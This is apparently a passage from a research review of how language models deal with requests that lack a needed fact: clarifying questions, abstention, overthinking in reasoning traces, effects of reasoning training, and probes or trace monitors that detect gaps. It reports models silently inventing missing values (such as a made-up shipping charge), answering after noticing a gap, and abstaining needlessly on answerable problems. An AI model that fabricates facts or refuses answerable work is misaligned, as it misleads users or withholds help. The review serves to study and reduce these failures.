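A statement with no question is an odd way to test whether a model will ask the user what they want. A person told only the speed of a bicycle would probably reply "What would you like to know?", but real users rarely send such messages. When a model assumes a goal for a long, vague request, the assumption is harder to notice because the answer may look like a reasonable reading of the request.

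### Results from newer models

Smaller open models from 2025 and 2026 still have trouble with incomplete problems. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, warning them in the prompt that information might be missing and telling them to stop as soon as they noticed. Every model was still worse at abstaining when it should than at answering when it could. Their traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The evidence that they were longer is weak (an estimated probability of 85%), and the increase is less clear than the doubling in the 2025 results.

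Larger models also struggle when the gap is harder to spot. For *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 274 incomplete problems that look complete at first glance. A response scored 0 for silently making up the missing fact, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for abstaining, 75 for giving an answer as a formula in the unknown quantity, and 100 for asking. GPT-5 averaged 20 and the other models they listed averaged between 4 and 12, all below the 25 that a model would have scored by stating an assumption every time.

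Some of the zero scores are harsh. One problem defines a function as the sum of a number's factors, but only for numbers below 10, then asks for a value that requires applying it to 11. Many people would use the definition anyway and expect the questioner to be satisfied. GPT-5 also did the scoring, although human experts agreed with about 98% of its judgements on a sample of its own responses.

Claude models have made clear progress on a related problem, questions that make no sense. Arena, which compares AI models, reports that on 100 such questions, the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far better than other companies' models at challenging them, and that extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting them. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until mid-2025.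 Later that year, Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena concludes that training can teach this skill. But a model that is good at challenging nonsense could still be poor at noticing that a sensible request lacks a fact.

### When a long trace is justified

A longer trace on an incomplete problem isn't necessarily wasteful, because the model may have to do some work before it can see the gap. One of the competition problems used by Fan and colleagues concerns 360 pupils, of whom 15 take none of three subjects and 15 take all three. There are 180 in calculus, 75 in both calculus and chemistry, 75 in both physics and chemistry, and 30 in both physics and calculus. Twice as many take chemistry as physics. If P pupils take physics and C take chemistry, then

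345 = 180 + P + C − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15

which simplifies to P + C = 330. Since C = 2P, the answer is 110. Suppose the problem didn't mention that chemistry has twice as many pupils. It would still contain plenty of numbers, and a solver would have to set up the equation to find that two unknowns remain.

A problem can also seem to lack information that it doesn't need. If a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, the final price is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times the original, a fall of 4%. The problem doesn't give the original price, but a model that asked for it at once would waste the user's time, because a line of algebra is enough to show that the answer doesn't depend on it.

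One of Tong and colleagues' problems describes a ten-question contest that adds points for each correct answer and subtracts points for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, but the problem doesn't give the point values. If a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, she got 7 right. If a correct answer earns 4 and a wrong one loses 7, she got 9 right. Both scoring rules fit, so the answer isn't unique, and a model could reasonably spend some tokens finding this out before asking for the point values.

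The CRITIC-math results suggest that some long traces are useful. With the implicit prompt and a premise missing, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 2.35 times as long as for complete problems when it went on to ask a question, and 2.15 times as long when it didn't. Qwen3-Plus showed the same pattern, at 1.81 and 1.49 times. But for Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, the traces that led to a question were much shorter than those that didn't. With the explicit prompt, all five models reasoned less before asking than before answering, so much of the extra length was evidently avoidable.

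Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed responses from 83 people who judged whether questions were answerable and then explained their answers. On average, they took about as long over unanswerable questions as answerable ones. The study used only 24 questions and the times included typing, so this is a rough guide. It suggests that spending as long on an incomplete problem as on a complete one is normal, but that spending two or three times as long needs explaining.

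Fan and colleagues found that in most of the traces they examined from four open models, the model suspected early on that a value was missing. This is better evidence of overthinking than token counts alone, which don't show when the model noticed the problem. If a model discovers the missing value only near the end, its earlier work may have been necessary, but if it suspects the problem at the start and then goes through the same assumptions repeatedly, most of the trace is waste.

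## Whether reasoning training makes models ask less

DeepSeek-R1 abstained less often than GPT-4o on problems with a missing fact, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show that reasoning training was the cause. Studies that come closer to comparing one model before and after this training mostly find that the reasoning version abstains less. They are weaker evidence that it asks fewer questions, because they counted questions, refusals and hedged answers together as abstentions.

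Reasoning training changes a model's weights, while a higher effort setting lets the same model use more tokens. Either one alone could reduce the number of questions the model asks.

### Models before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. Asking the user would help with the missing weight but not with an unsolved problem in physics.

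The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The researchers compared DeepSeek's reasoning version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was also lower on mathematics and science questions, although s1.1 solved more of the complete problems in these subjects than the original Qwen model.

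Many of the incomplete mathematics and science problems were rather artificial, because the researchers made them by deleting everything before the final question. The sprint problem would become "How many total meters does he run a week?", which few real users would send on its own.

The 2025 study by Fan and colleagues includes the same Qwen pair, tested on problems that mostly keep their context. The table shows how often each version abstained.

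| Problem set | Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with undefined variables | 44.0% | 18.0% |
| Swapped questions | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| School problems missing a number | 44.0% | 16.0% |
| Competition problems missing a premise | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The abstention rate drops sharply on the school problems. A general reluctance to answer can't explain the original model's higher rate, since it abstained on only 0.5% of the complete versions. The rate doesn't change on the competition problems, but that set is small and the original model rarely abstained on it.

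Both reasoning models in the AbstentionBench comparison learned by imitating traces from a stronger reasoning model, a method called distillation. The comparison therefore shows the effect of copying long reasoning, but it doesn't directly test the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1.

Tsvilodub and colleagues extended the comparison to six pairs of open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, including newer ones from the Qwen3 and Olmo families. They used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school mathematics problems, some of them missing a number. In four of the six pairs, the ordinary version was better at abstaining when it should than at answering correctly when it could. The reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern. In a statistical model of all the results, the difference between the two kinds of model was 1.67 in log-odds (95% interval 1.54 to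 1.80), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 1.67 figure describes the gap between answering and abstaining, which can widen even if abstention stays the same. Suppose an ordinary model answers 70% of the complete problems correctly and abstains on 80% of the incomplete ones. If reasoning training raises its accuracy to 90% without changing its abstention rate, that rate goes from 10 points above its accuracy to 10 points below. Tsvilodub and colleagues also report that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, but the 1.67 combines any such loss with the gain in answering.

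Some of the pairs are also not strictly "before" and "after" versions of the same model. DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Meta's base model, which had only learned to predict text, but the study compared it with Meta's instruction-tuned version of that base model. The two therefore differ in Meta's instruction tuning as well as in reasoning training.

### How people handled the same questions

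The human study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, discussed under overthinking, also measured how accurately people recognized unanswerable questions. The researchers recruited 126 participants and kept the 83 who passed an attention check. Before typing anything, each participant pressed a button to say whether the question was answerable. Some questions were worth more points towards a small bonus.

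People recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were more accurate on answerable ones. They took similar amounts of time on both kinds, and typing time doesn't explain this, because the time to the first button press was also similar. The data are consistent with a difference in time of up to about 13% in one direction or 21% in the other, but not with the doubling that some reasoning models showed in 2025.

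All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, but their tasks differed. The participants had to decide first whether each question was answerable. The models were warned that information might be missing, but they replied in free text and could go straight to an answer. Su and Cardie's results suggest that this difference matters, since their models recognized many ambiguous questions when asked directly but almost never raised the ambiguity themselves.

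People and models also made different mistakes. People who answered an unanswerable question often drew on their own situation, for instance by naming their own country's prime minister when the question didn't say which country. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number and calculate with it.

### More reasoning from the same model

A second kind of experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes how long the model reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it give a final answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the complete problems. On the incomplete ones, its recall stayed about the same on one set of school problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama showed the same trend, but changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

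This experiment also suggests that the token limit didn't cause the reasoning models' low recall in the main comparison, where they were limited to about 4,000 tokens before answering. The limit probably cut off many of s1.1's traces, since the model averaged 5,024 tokens on school problems with a missing number in tests by Fan and colleagues. But a higher limit didn't raise recall, as it should have if these interruptions were the cause.

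Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about asking in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, because they counted the questions a model asked. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions at five effort levels (none, low, medium, high and extra high). At each turn, the model could either answer or ask a question, up to a limit of ten questions. A second language model, which knew the intended meaning, simulated the user and replied in one sentence.

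GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low. More effort improved its answers only slightly, and not steadily. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Claude asked few questions under every method tested, so extra reasoning could not lower the number much.

The weights, the prompt and the simulated user were the same at every effort level, so for GPT-5.4-mini, the effort setting probably caused the change. But the comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model had already been trained to reason, even when the setting was "none". The researchers suggest that the model used the extra tokens to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the results and did not examine the reasoning.

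The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the model to ask only if a clarification would "substantially help". A model that thinks for longer might apply this rule more strictly. But Llama 3.1 8B, an older model without reasoning training, still averaged 3.8 questions per conversation under the same instructions. Its answers scored 0.54 out of 1, compared with 0.49 when it answered immediately without asking.

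Asking fewer questions can also be an improvement. In one version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer, and the prompt encouraged the model to answer early and learn from the correction. A model can also cover several meanings in one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini at low effort didn't ask which version the user meant. It listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions, which would have satisfied a user who meant the remake. GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from 1947.

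### Fine-tuning on 50 responses

Distillation may pass on a stronger model's habits along with its skills. To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a small non-reasoning model, on just 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to formulas with undefined variables. They then tested it on school math problems with and without a missing number.

After this brief training, the model wrote much longer responses to both kinds of problem. It also began writing more when a number was missing than when the problem was complete, and it abstained less often on the incomplete problems. The researchers conclude that overthinking can spread from one model to another through distillation.

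The result shows that a very small amount of training can change how a model treats missing information, even on a different type of problem, but not that long reasoning caused the change. In the main tests, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of these formulas. At that rate, about 3 of the 50 responses would have been abstentions, and the other 47 would have shown the model how to answer a question that has no answer. The small model may have learned to do the same.

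Two further versions of the experiment would help settle this. In one, the 50 examples would contain equally long reasoning but end by pointing out the undefined variables. In the other, the examples would be short responses that give an unjustified answer. If long reasoning is the cause, the first set should still reduce abstention. If the model copies the kind of reply it sees, only the second set should reduce it.

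### Evidence that reasoning increases questions

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) suggests the opposite. The study used 100 conversations between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. In each pair, an architect could see the target structure and described it to a builder, who placed the blocks. The researchers gave language models each conversation up to a point where a question might be useful and recorded how each model replied.

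They counted how many questions each model asked. For 16 ambiguous references to objects, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends, one person also judged whether the model's question addressed the ambiguity.

| Model | Questions asked | Questions addressing an ambiguous object |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown a worked example | 327 | 3 |
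| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models ask more questions, and more relevant ones. The best support comes from the first two rows, where the same model asked about 10% more questions when told to think step by step. The worked example produced a larger rise of 18%, but it included reasoning about an ambiguity that ended with a question, so it demonstrated asking as well as reasoning.

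The other rows provide little evidence about reasoning training. The study counts the two Llama 3 models as reasoning models, but Meta released them as ordinary instruction-tuned models. Llama 3.3 70B asked the most questions, so if anything, the table shows that an ordinary model can ask more than a small reasoning model. The table also lacks a version of DeepSeek-R1 8B from before its reasoning training. The counts of relevant questions are too small for firm conclusions, and the prompt required the builder to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear.

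The examples are still informative because they show models asking useful questions that people didn't. In one conversation, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The human builder went ahead, then had to rebuild much of the structure. Given the same instruction, a model asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane. People in these conversations rarely asked about ambiguous words. They tended to act first and then ask something like "is this right?", which does little harm when a wrong block is easy to remove.

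Other results show that a reasoning model can be good at noticing problems with a question. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o. Kirichenko and colleagues found that o1 also did better than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, although not on their benchmark as a whole. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning training, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training too. But the results do show that reasoning training doesn't always leave a model worse at abstaining than ordinary models.

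### Why reasoning training might reduce abstention

The leading explanation is that reasoning training rewards answers and never rewards questions. If a model has probability p of solving a training problem, answering earns an average reward of p, so answering is better than asking even when p is only 0.01.

The incentives change if some training problems are incomplete and the model can earn a reward of 1 by asking for the missing fact. Let s be the probability, given the prompt, that a fact is missing. Answering then earns (1 − s)p on average, and asking earns s. Asking is better when

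s > p / (1 + p)

The threshold is about 0.44 for a model that would solve 80% of such problems if they were complete, and about 0.17 for one that would solve 20%. When every training problem is complete, s is always 0, so the model never has a reason to ask.

This explains why a model would stop asking about problems like those in its training. The claim that the habit carries over to incomplete problems and everyday requests needs separate evidence. Some comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies in order and found that abstention got worse in the stage that used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Tülu 3 does not write the very long reasoning traces of a model like DeepSeek-R1, so the reward may worsen abstention even without them.

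However, other training can also have this effect, as it did in the same models. For questions with a missing fact, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage, when Tülu 3 learned to imitate example responses to instructions. The researchers suggest that few of those examples lacked necessary information. That stage and the next, which used human preferences, improved abstention on most other kinds of unanswerable question. Tülu's training data also included examples from a dataset that forms part of the benchmark, which complicates these results.

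An experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues further supports the reward explanation. They further trained several reasoning models on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. In one version, they rewarded the model only for a correct final response, and abstaining counted as correct when the question was unanswerable. For three models with about 4 billion parameters, recall on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective and false-premise questions, rose from 69% to 85%. Accuracy on comparable answerable questions fell from 72% to 69%.

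The average length of the traces on unanswerable questions hardly changed across the four models in the experiment, from 1,261 tokens before the training to 1,170 after it. Models can therefore reason at length and still abstain better when the reward favours abstention. This counts against the view of Fan and colleagues, who attribute the problem mainly to weak limits on length during reinforcement learning. But the experiment had no comparison group that received the same amount of training on answerable questions alone, so it shows that rewards can improve abstention but doesn't prove that they caused the original decline.

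A reward for final answers could also explain why models answer after noticing that information is missing, since it gives them no credit for acting on that suspicion. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 suspected that something was missing in 95.5% of the incomplete school problems but abstained on only 16.5%.

### How measurement could exaggerate the effect

An apparent fall in asking could also come from how researchers measure it. In both sets of before-and-after comparisons, another language model classified each response as an abstention or not. An answer to an ambiguous question can count as an abstention if it covers each meaning or includes enough caveats. If reasoning training makes final answers more concise, the abstention rate could fall because the answers lose their caveats, even if the model asks as many questions as before.

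The ordinary models in these comparisons may have asked few questions to begin with, since the models Su and Cardie tested very rarely asked any. If so, most of the abstentions that disappeared must have been refusals or hedged answers.

The judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge matched human labels 88% of the time, but they checked it on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. It might be less accurate on responses from reasoning models. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave their judge the correct label but told it to rely mainly on the question and reference answers. Seeing the label could have led the judge to accept too many borderline responses.

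Prompts affect the results too. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. A prompt can therefore hide part of the effect of training or make it look larger. A prompt given to two models can't by itself explain a difference between them, but they may respond to it differently. If a reasoning model follows instructions more closely, an instruction to give a final answer would reduce its questions more than an ordinary model's.

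### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would start with one instruction-tuned model that already asks useful questions fairly often, so that a fall would be visible. Researchers would make three copies and give each the same amount of further training:

- The first copy would learn to solve complete problems with long traces, and only correct answers would earn a reward.
- The second would train on the same problems with the same reward, but with a strict limit on the length of its traces.
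- The third would train on an unrelated task, such as matching a writing style.

All three would then face the same incomplete problems. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of change from the original model:

| Explanation | Long traces, answers rewarded | Short traces, answers rewarded | Unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for answers discourages questions | Fewer questions | Fewer questions | No change |
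| Long reasoning discourages questions | Fewer questions | No change | No change |
| Any further training erodes the habit | Fewer questions | Fewer questions | Fewer questions |

If the first copy asked much less than the second, and the second asked less than the third, both the reward and the length of the reasoning would probably matter. A fourth copy could be trained with long traces on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, and rewarded for asking when a fact is missing. If it kept asking, developers could prevent the drop in questions without giving up long reasoning.

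To rule out measurement effects, researchers would sort the replies into questions that identify the missing fact, other questions, refusals, answers that state an assumption, and answers that guess without saying so. People would check a sample of replies from every copy. Researchers would also test each copy with a neutral prompt, one that invites questions and one that discourages them. If the copies differed only under the discouraging prompt, training would have changed how they follow that instruction more than their general willingness to ask.

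The test set would need a complete version of every incomplete problem, because a model that asks about everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, since two runs with the same data and rewards can produce models that behave somewhat differently.

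## Detecting that more thought will not help

When a request lacks a fact the model needs, the reasoning trace often contains signs of the gap long before the model stops. Checking for these signs takes little compute because the model has already written the text. Comparing several attempts at the same request takes several times the compute of a single attempt. A detector that reads the model's internal state runs quickly, but building one requires access to the model's weights and a set of labelled examples.

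Most of these methods detect that the model is likely to fail, and a missing fact is only one cause of failure. If the problem is complete but too hard for the model, asking the user will not help.

### Doubt and hedging in the trace

Fan and colleagues split traces into steps at blank lines and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the problem had a solution. The table shows the results for school problems with a number removed.

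| Model | Traces expressing doubt | Average step of first doubt | Average steps in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 |
| QwQ | 99.6% | 1.8 | 98 |
| s1.1 | 100% | 1.6 | 80 |

Few of these traces ended in abstention. The DeepSeek version of Qwen abstained on about 25% of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1 abstained on even fewer. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace. A monitor that reads the trace could therefore interrupt the model early and save most of the tokens. But these figures cover only incomplete problems, and a useful monitor must also avoid interrupting a model that briefly doubts a problem it can solve.

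Hedging words are even easier to count. The count should allow for length, because longer responses contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps" about 0.8 times per step when a number was missing from the problem, and 0.2 times per step when the problem was complete. But "check", which is also associated with second thoughts, became rarer per step when a number was missing.

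Repetition is a weaker sign. Fan and colleagues measured how similar the steps of s1.1's longer responses were to one another, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.50 for incomplete problems and 0.45 for complete ones. That difference is probably too small to tell from a single trace whether the problem is incomplete.

Hedging also rises when a complete problem is too hard. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tracked confident and uncertain phrases in the traces of four open models on competition mathematics. They divided each trace into equal stages and measured the density of uncertain phrases, D_U, and of confident ones, D_C, at each stage t. They predicted a wrong answer when

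share of stages so far with D_U(t) > D_C(t) > α

where α is a threshold chosen on separate problems. This rule separated the problems that the models solved from those they got wrong with an average accuracy of about 86%. All the problems were complete, so the models' hedging reflected difficulty and not a missing fact.

Agents show no sign of difficulty when some kinds of information are missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents' work on complete tasks with their work on versions that lack information. When background context was unclear or missing, agents used about 67,000 more tokens on average without succeeding more often. When a constraint was missing, they finished the task as often as with full information, but every finished run broke the constraint. Huang and colleagues describe how this can happen in a conversation. A model fills in a value at an early turn without saying so,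 every later turn builds on it, and the assumption appears only in the final answer, if at all.

### From noticing a gap to abstaining

A model can fail on an incomplete problem because it never notices the gap or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measure the two faults separately. The detection rate is the share of incomplete problems where the trace recognizes that something is missing. Since every abstention they checked by hand followed such a recognition,

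abstention rate = detection rate × share of detected gaps that lead to abstention

DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5 14B detected 45.3% of the gaps and abstained on 41.1% of those, or 18.6% of all the gaps. The detection rate is much lower than the rates of doubt that Fan and colleagues found, probably in part because this test also included history, science and medical questions, where gaps may be harder to spot than in a short word problem.

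Gu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before starting to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether this is enough and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. The main part of the reward is +1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and -1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

The table compares this method, called Judge-Then-Solve, with the original models and with a prompt that tells the model to check for missing information first. The last two columns give the results on complete problems.

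| Model and method | Gaps detected | Abstained on incomplete problems | Attempted an answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B version, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B version, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B version, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
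| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. But Qwen3 detected no more gaps after training than with the prompt alone, and it still missed the gap in about 27% of the incomplete problems. Prompting alone produced most of Qwen3's improvement, with far fewer needless abstentions than training.

A model that judges a problem before solving it may also miss gaps that become clear only after some work, like the one in the problem about 360 pupils. It may instead abstain on a problem that turns out not to need the missing fact.

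### When separate attempts disagree

If a model answers the same request several times and the answers differ, the attempts may have assumed different facts, or some of them may contain mistakes. Asking the user can resolve the disagreement only when it comes from different assumptions about the facts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the sprint problem without the sprint length. Four assume 60 metres and get 540, and four assume 100 metres and get 900. Now suppose it makes eight attempts at the complete problem. Four correctly get 540, and four forget that James runs three times a week and get 180. The answers split four to four in both cases, but asking "How long is each sprint?" would resolve the disagreement only in the first. In the second, the user has already given every fact, so the model should check its work.

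Entropy can separate the two causes. Let Y be the answer and A the facts that an attempt assumes. Then

H(Y) = I(Y; A) + H(Y | A)

The first term on the right measures disagreement due to different assumptions, and the second measures disagreement that remains among attempts with the same assumptions. Both examples have a total entropy of 1 bit. It comes entirely from the first term when the length is missing and entirely from the second when the problem is complete.

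This calculation needs several attempts for each assumption. If eight attempts make eight different assumptions, the second term is automatically zero because no two attempts share an assumption, and every mistake looks like the effect of an assumption. It is better to choose a few plausible values for the missing fact and solve the problem several times with each.

Attempts can also agree because they all miss the same gap, as they would if every attempt at the quarterly report chose the calendar quarter. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for finding such gaps when the question is about a given text. The model generates several guesses about what information is missing, combines them into a single claim and checks that claim against the text. Comparing these guesses instead of final answers can reveal an assumption that all the attempts share.

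### Reading a model's hidden states

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns this list into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. With h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, so p is about 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. Researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples, so the labels determine what the probe detects.

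Zhang and colleagues labelled questions by whether the model eventually answered them correctly. They read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began reasoning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a linear classifier separated with 98% accuracy the questions the model would solve from those it would not. Results were similar for the other three models.

The second group, which the paper calls "unsolvable", consisted of ordinary competition problems that stated all the necessary facts. A stronger model could solve them, and the user would have nothing to add. The four competitions also supplied only about 120 problems. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier on school mathematics alone, its accuracy for gpt-oss-20b fell to about 80%. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly be detecting difficult questions.

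Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems. These labels come closer to what a system needs when deciding whether to ask. The training data were 2,000 pairs of problems, with hidden states taken from throughout the trace. Some of the unanswerable problems lacked a key fact or the question itself, while others had ambiguous or unrealistic conditions. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

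When the models failed to abstain, they sometimes made up missing information, such as a $9.99 shipping charge that the problem hadn't mentioned. At other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, as with a problem about an undefined operation between two numbers. In more than half of these repetitive traces, the model would say "I don't know" if the researchers interrupted it at some point and demanded an answer.

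Liu and colleagues used their probe to decide when to interrupt the model. The system checked the hidden states at the end of each reasoning segment. If the estimated probability that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, the system added an instruction not to assume missing facts and prompted the model to conclude. The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

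| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Abstained with the right reason, after | Answerable problems solved, before | Answerable problems solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 53.2% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 61.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
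| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 69.0% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The column for the right reason is the most relevant to asking the user, because a model that can't say what is wrong with a problem can't ask for the right fact. The models were told to reply "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked a good question.

Stopping the reasoning early was much less effective without an instruction telling the model that it could ask or abstain. In three models tested this way, early stopping reduced circular traces but increased made-up answers, which rose from 16.6% to 30.3% with Qwen3-8B. A system that cuts off a long trace therefore also has to include that instruction.

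A developer without access to hidden states can interrupt the model each time it writes "wait" and check whether it outputs "I don't know". This raised abstention to between 42% and 67% for the same three models, compared with 61% to 75% with the probe. This method requires a visible reasoning trace, which many companies hide or summarize.

### Errors that a probe can find but not fix

Detecting that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal how to correct it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to recognize traces that ended in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, an ordinary model, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one about 95% of the time. Checking whether five attempts agreed distinguished such pairs 82% of the time and required five times as much generation.

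The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of this model and a 7-billion-parameter version:

- Removing the probe's error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- Picking the trace with the lowest error score from 12 attempts gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
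- Having the models retry their answers lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Mixing in hidden states from correct traces in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

The probe's error scores may also partly reflect how hard a problem is. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem. In most of the ordinary models they compared, the wrong traces had clearly higher error scores. They found no reliable difference for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it had both kinds of trace for only 14 problems.

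Asking a question doesn't fix the errors either if the reply brings no new information. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), small models paused during a mathematics problem to write a question, and in most experiments a copy of the same model answered it. Even before the reply, a probe could predict from the change in hidden states whether the final answer would be right. To decide when to intervene, the researchers combined this probe with a separate model that scores reasoning steps.

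The system intervened in 277 cases where the model's usual answer was wrong and 262 where it was right. Accuracy in these cases rose by only 0.22 percentage points on average, because the interventions spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. All the problems were complete and the copy had no information that the first model lacked, so the result is little evidence about asking a user who has a missing fact. But it shows that a sign of probable error is a poor reason to interrupt a model with a question.

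### Different failures need different responses

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, distinguish three ways a model can fail on a complete problem. They took incorrect reasoning traces from two small Qwen3 models, restarted the reasoning from various points and counted how often the continuations reached the correct answer. The table includes these three types and adds a fourth, missing facts.

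| Cause of the wrong answer | Evidence | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary fact is missing | The answer changes with the value assumed | Look it up or ask the user |
| The problem is beyond the model | Continuations almost never succeed, even from the start | Use a stronger model or a tool, or admit defeat |
| One step ruined the trace | Continuations succeed before that step but almost never after it | Go back to before the step |
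| The attempt went wrong but was still recoverable | Continuations succeed from every point tested | Try again |

Subhnil and colleagues studied three types of failure, the most common being problems beyond the model's ability. An ordinary correctness probe didn't sort the failures into types and missed many of them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of the traces ruined by one step, and 47% of the recoverable ones, as more likely right than wrong.

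The restarting method takes too much computation for everyday use and needs an answer key. But the table shows why a system shouldn't ask the user a question every time it predicts it will fail. A needless question could also make the user think the problem was incomplete.

### A stepwise test for missing facts

A model can test for a missing fact more directly, without a probe or a prediction of failure:

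1. List the facts that the response depends on.
2. Look for each one in the request, the conversation and any available files or tools.
3. For each fact that is still an assumption, try other plausible values and work out the response again.
4. If the response changes in a way that matters to the user, consider asking about that fact. Otherwise, continue.

Suppose a user asks how many 5-litre tins of a particular paint they need for the walls of a room that is 4 metres by 5 metres and 2.5 metres high. The walls have a total area of 18 × 2.5 = 45 square metres. The model looks up the paint and finds that a litre covers 12 square metres. It still doesn't know the number of coats, c, or the area of the doors and windows, w. The number of tins is

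c(45 − w) / (5 × 12)

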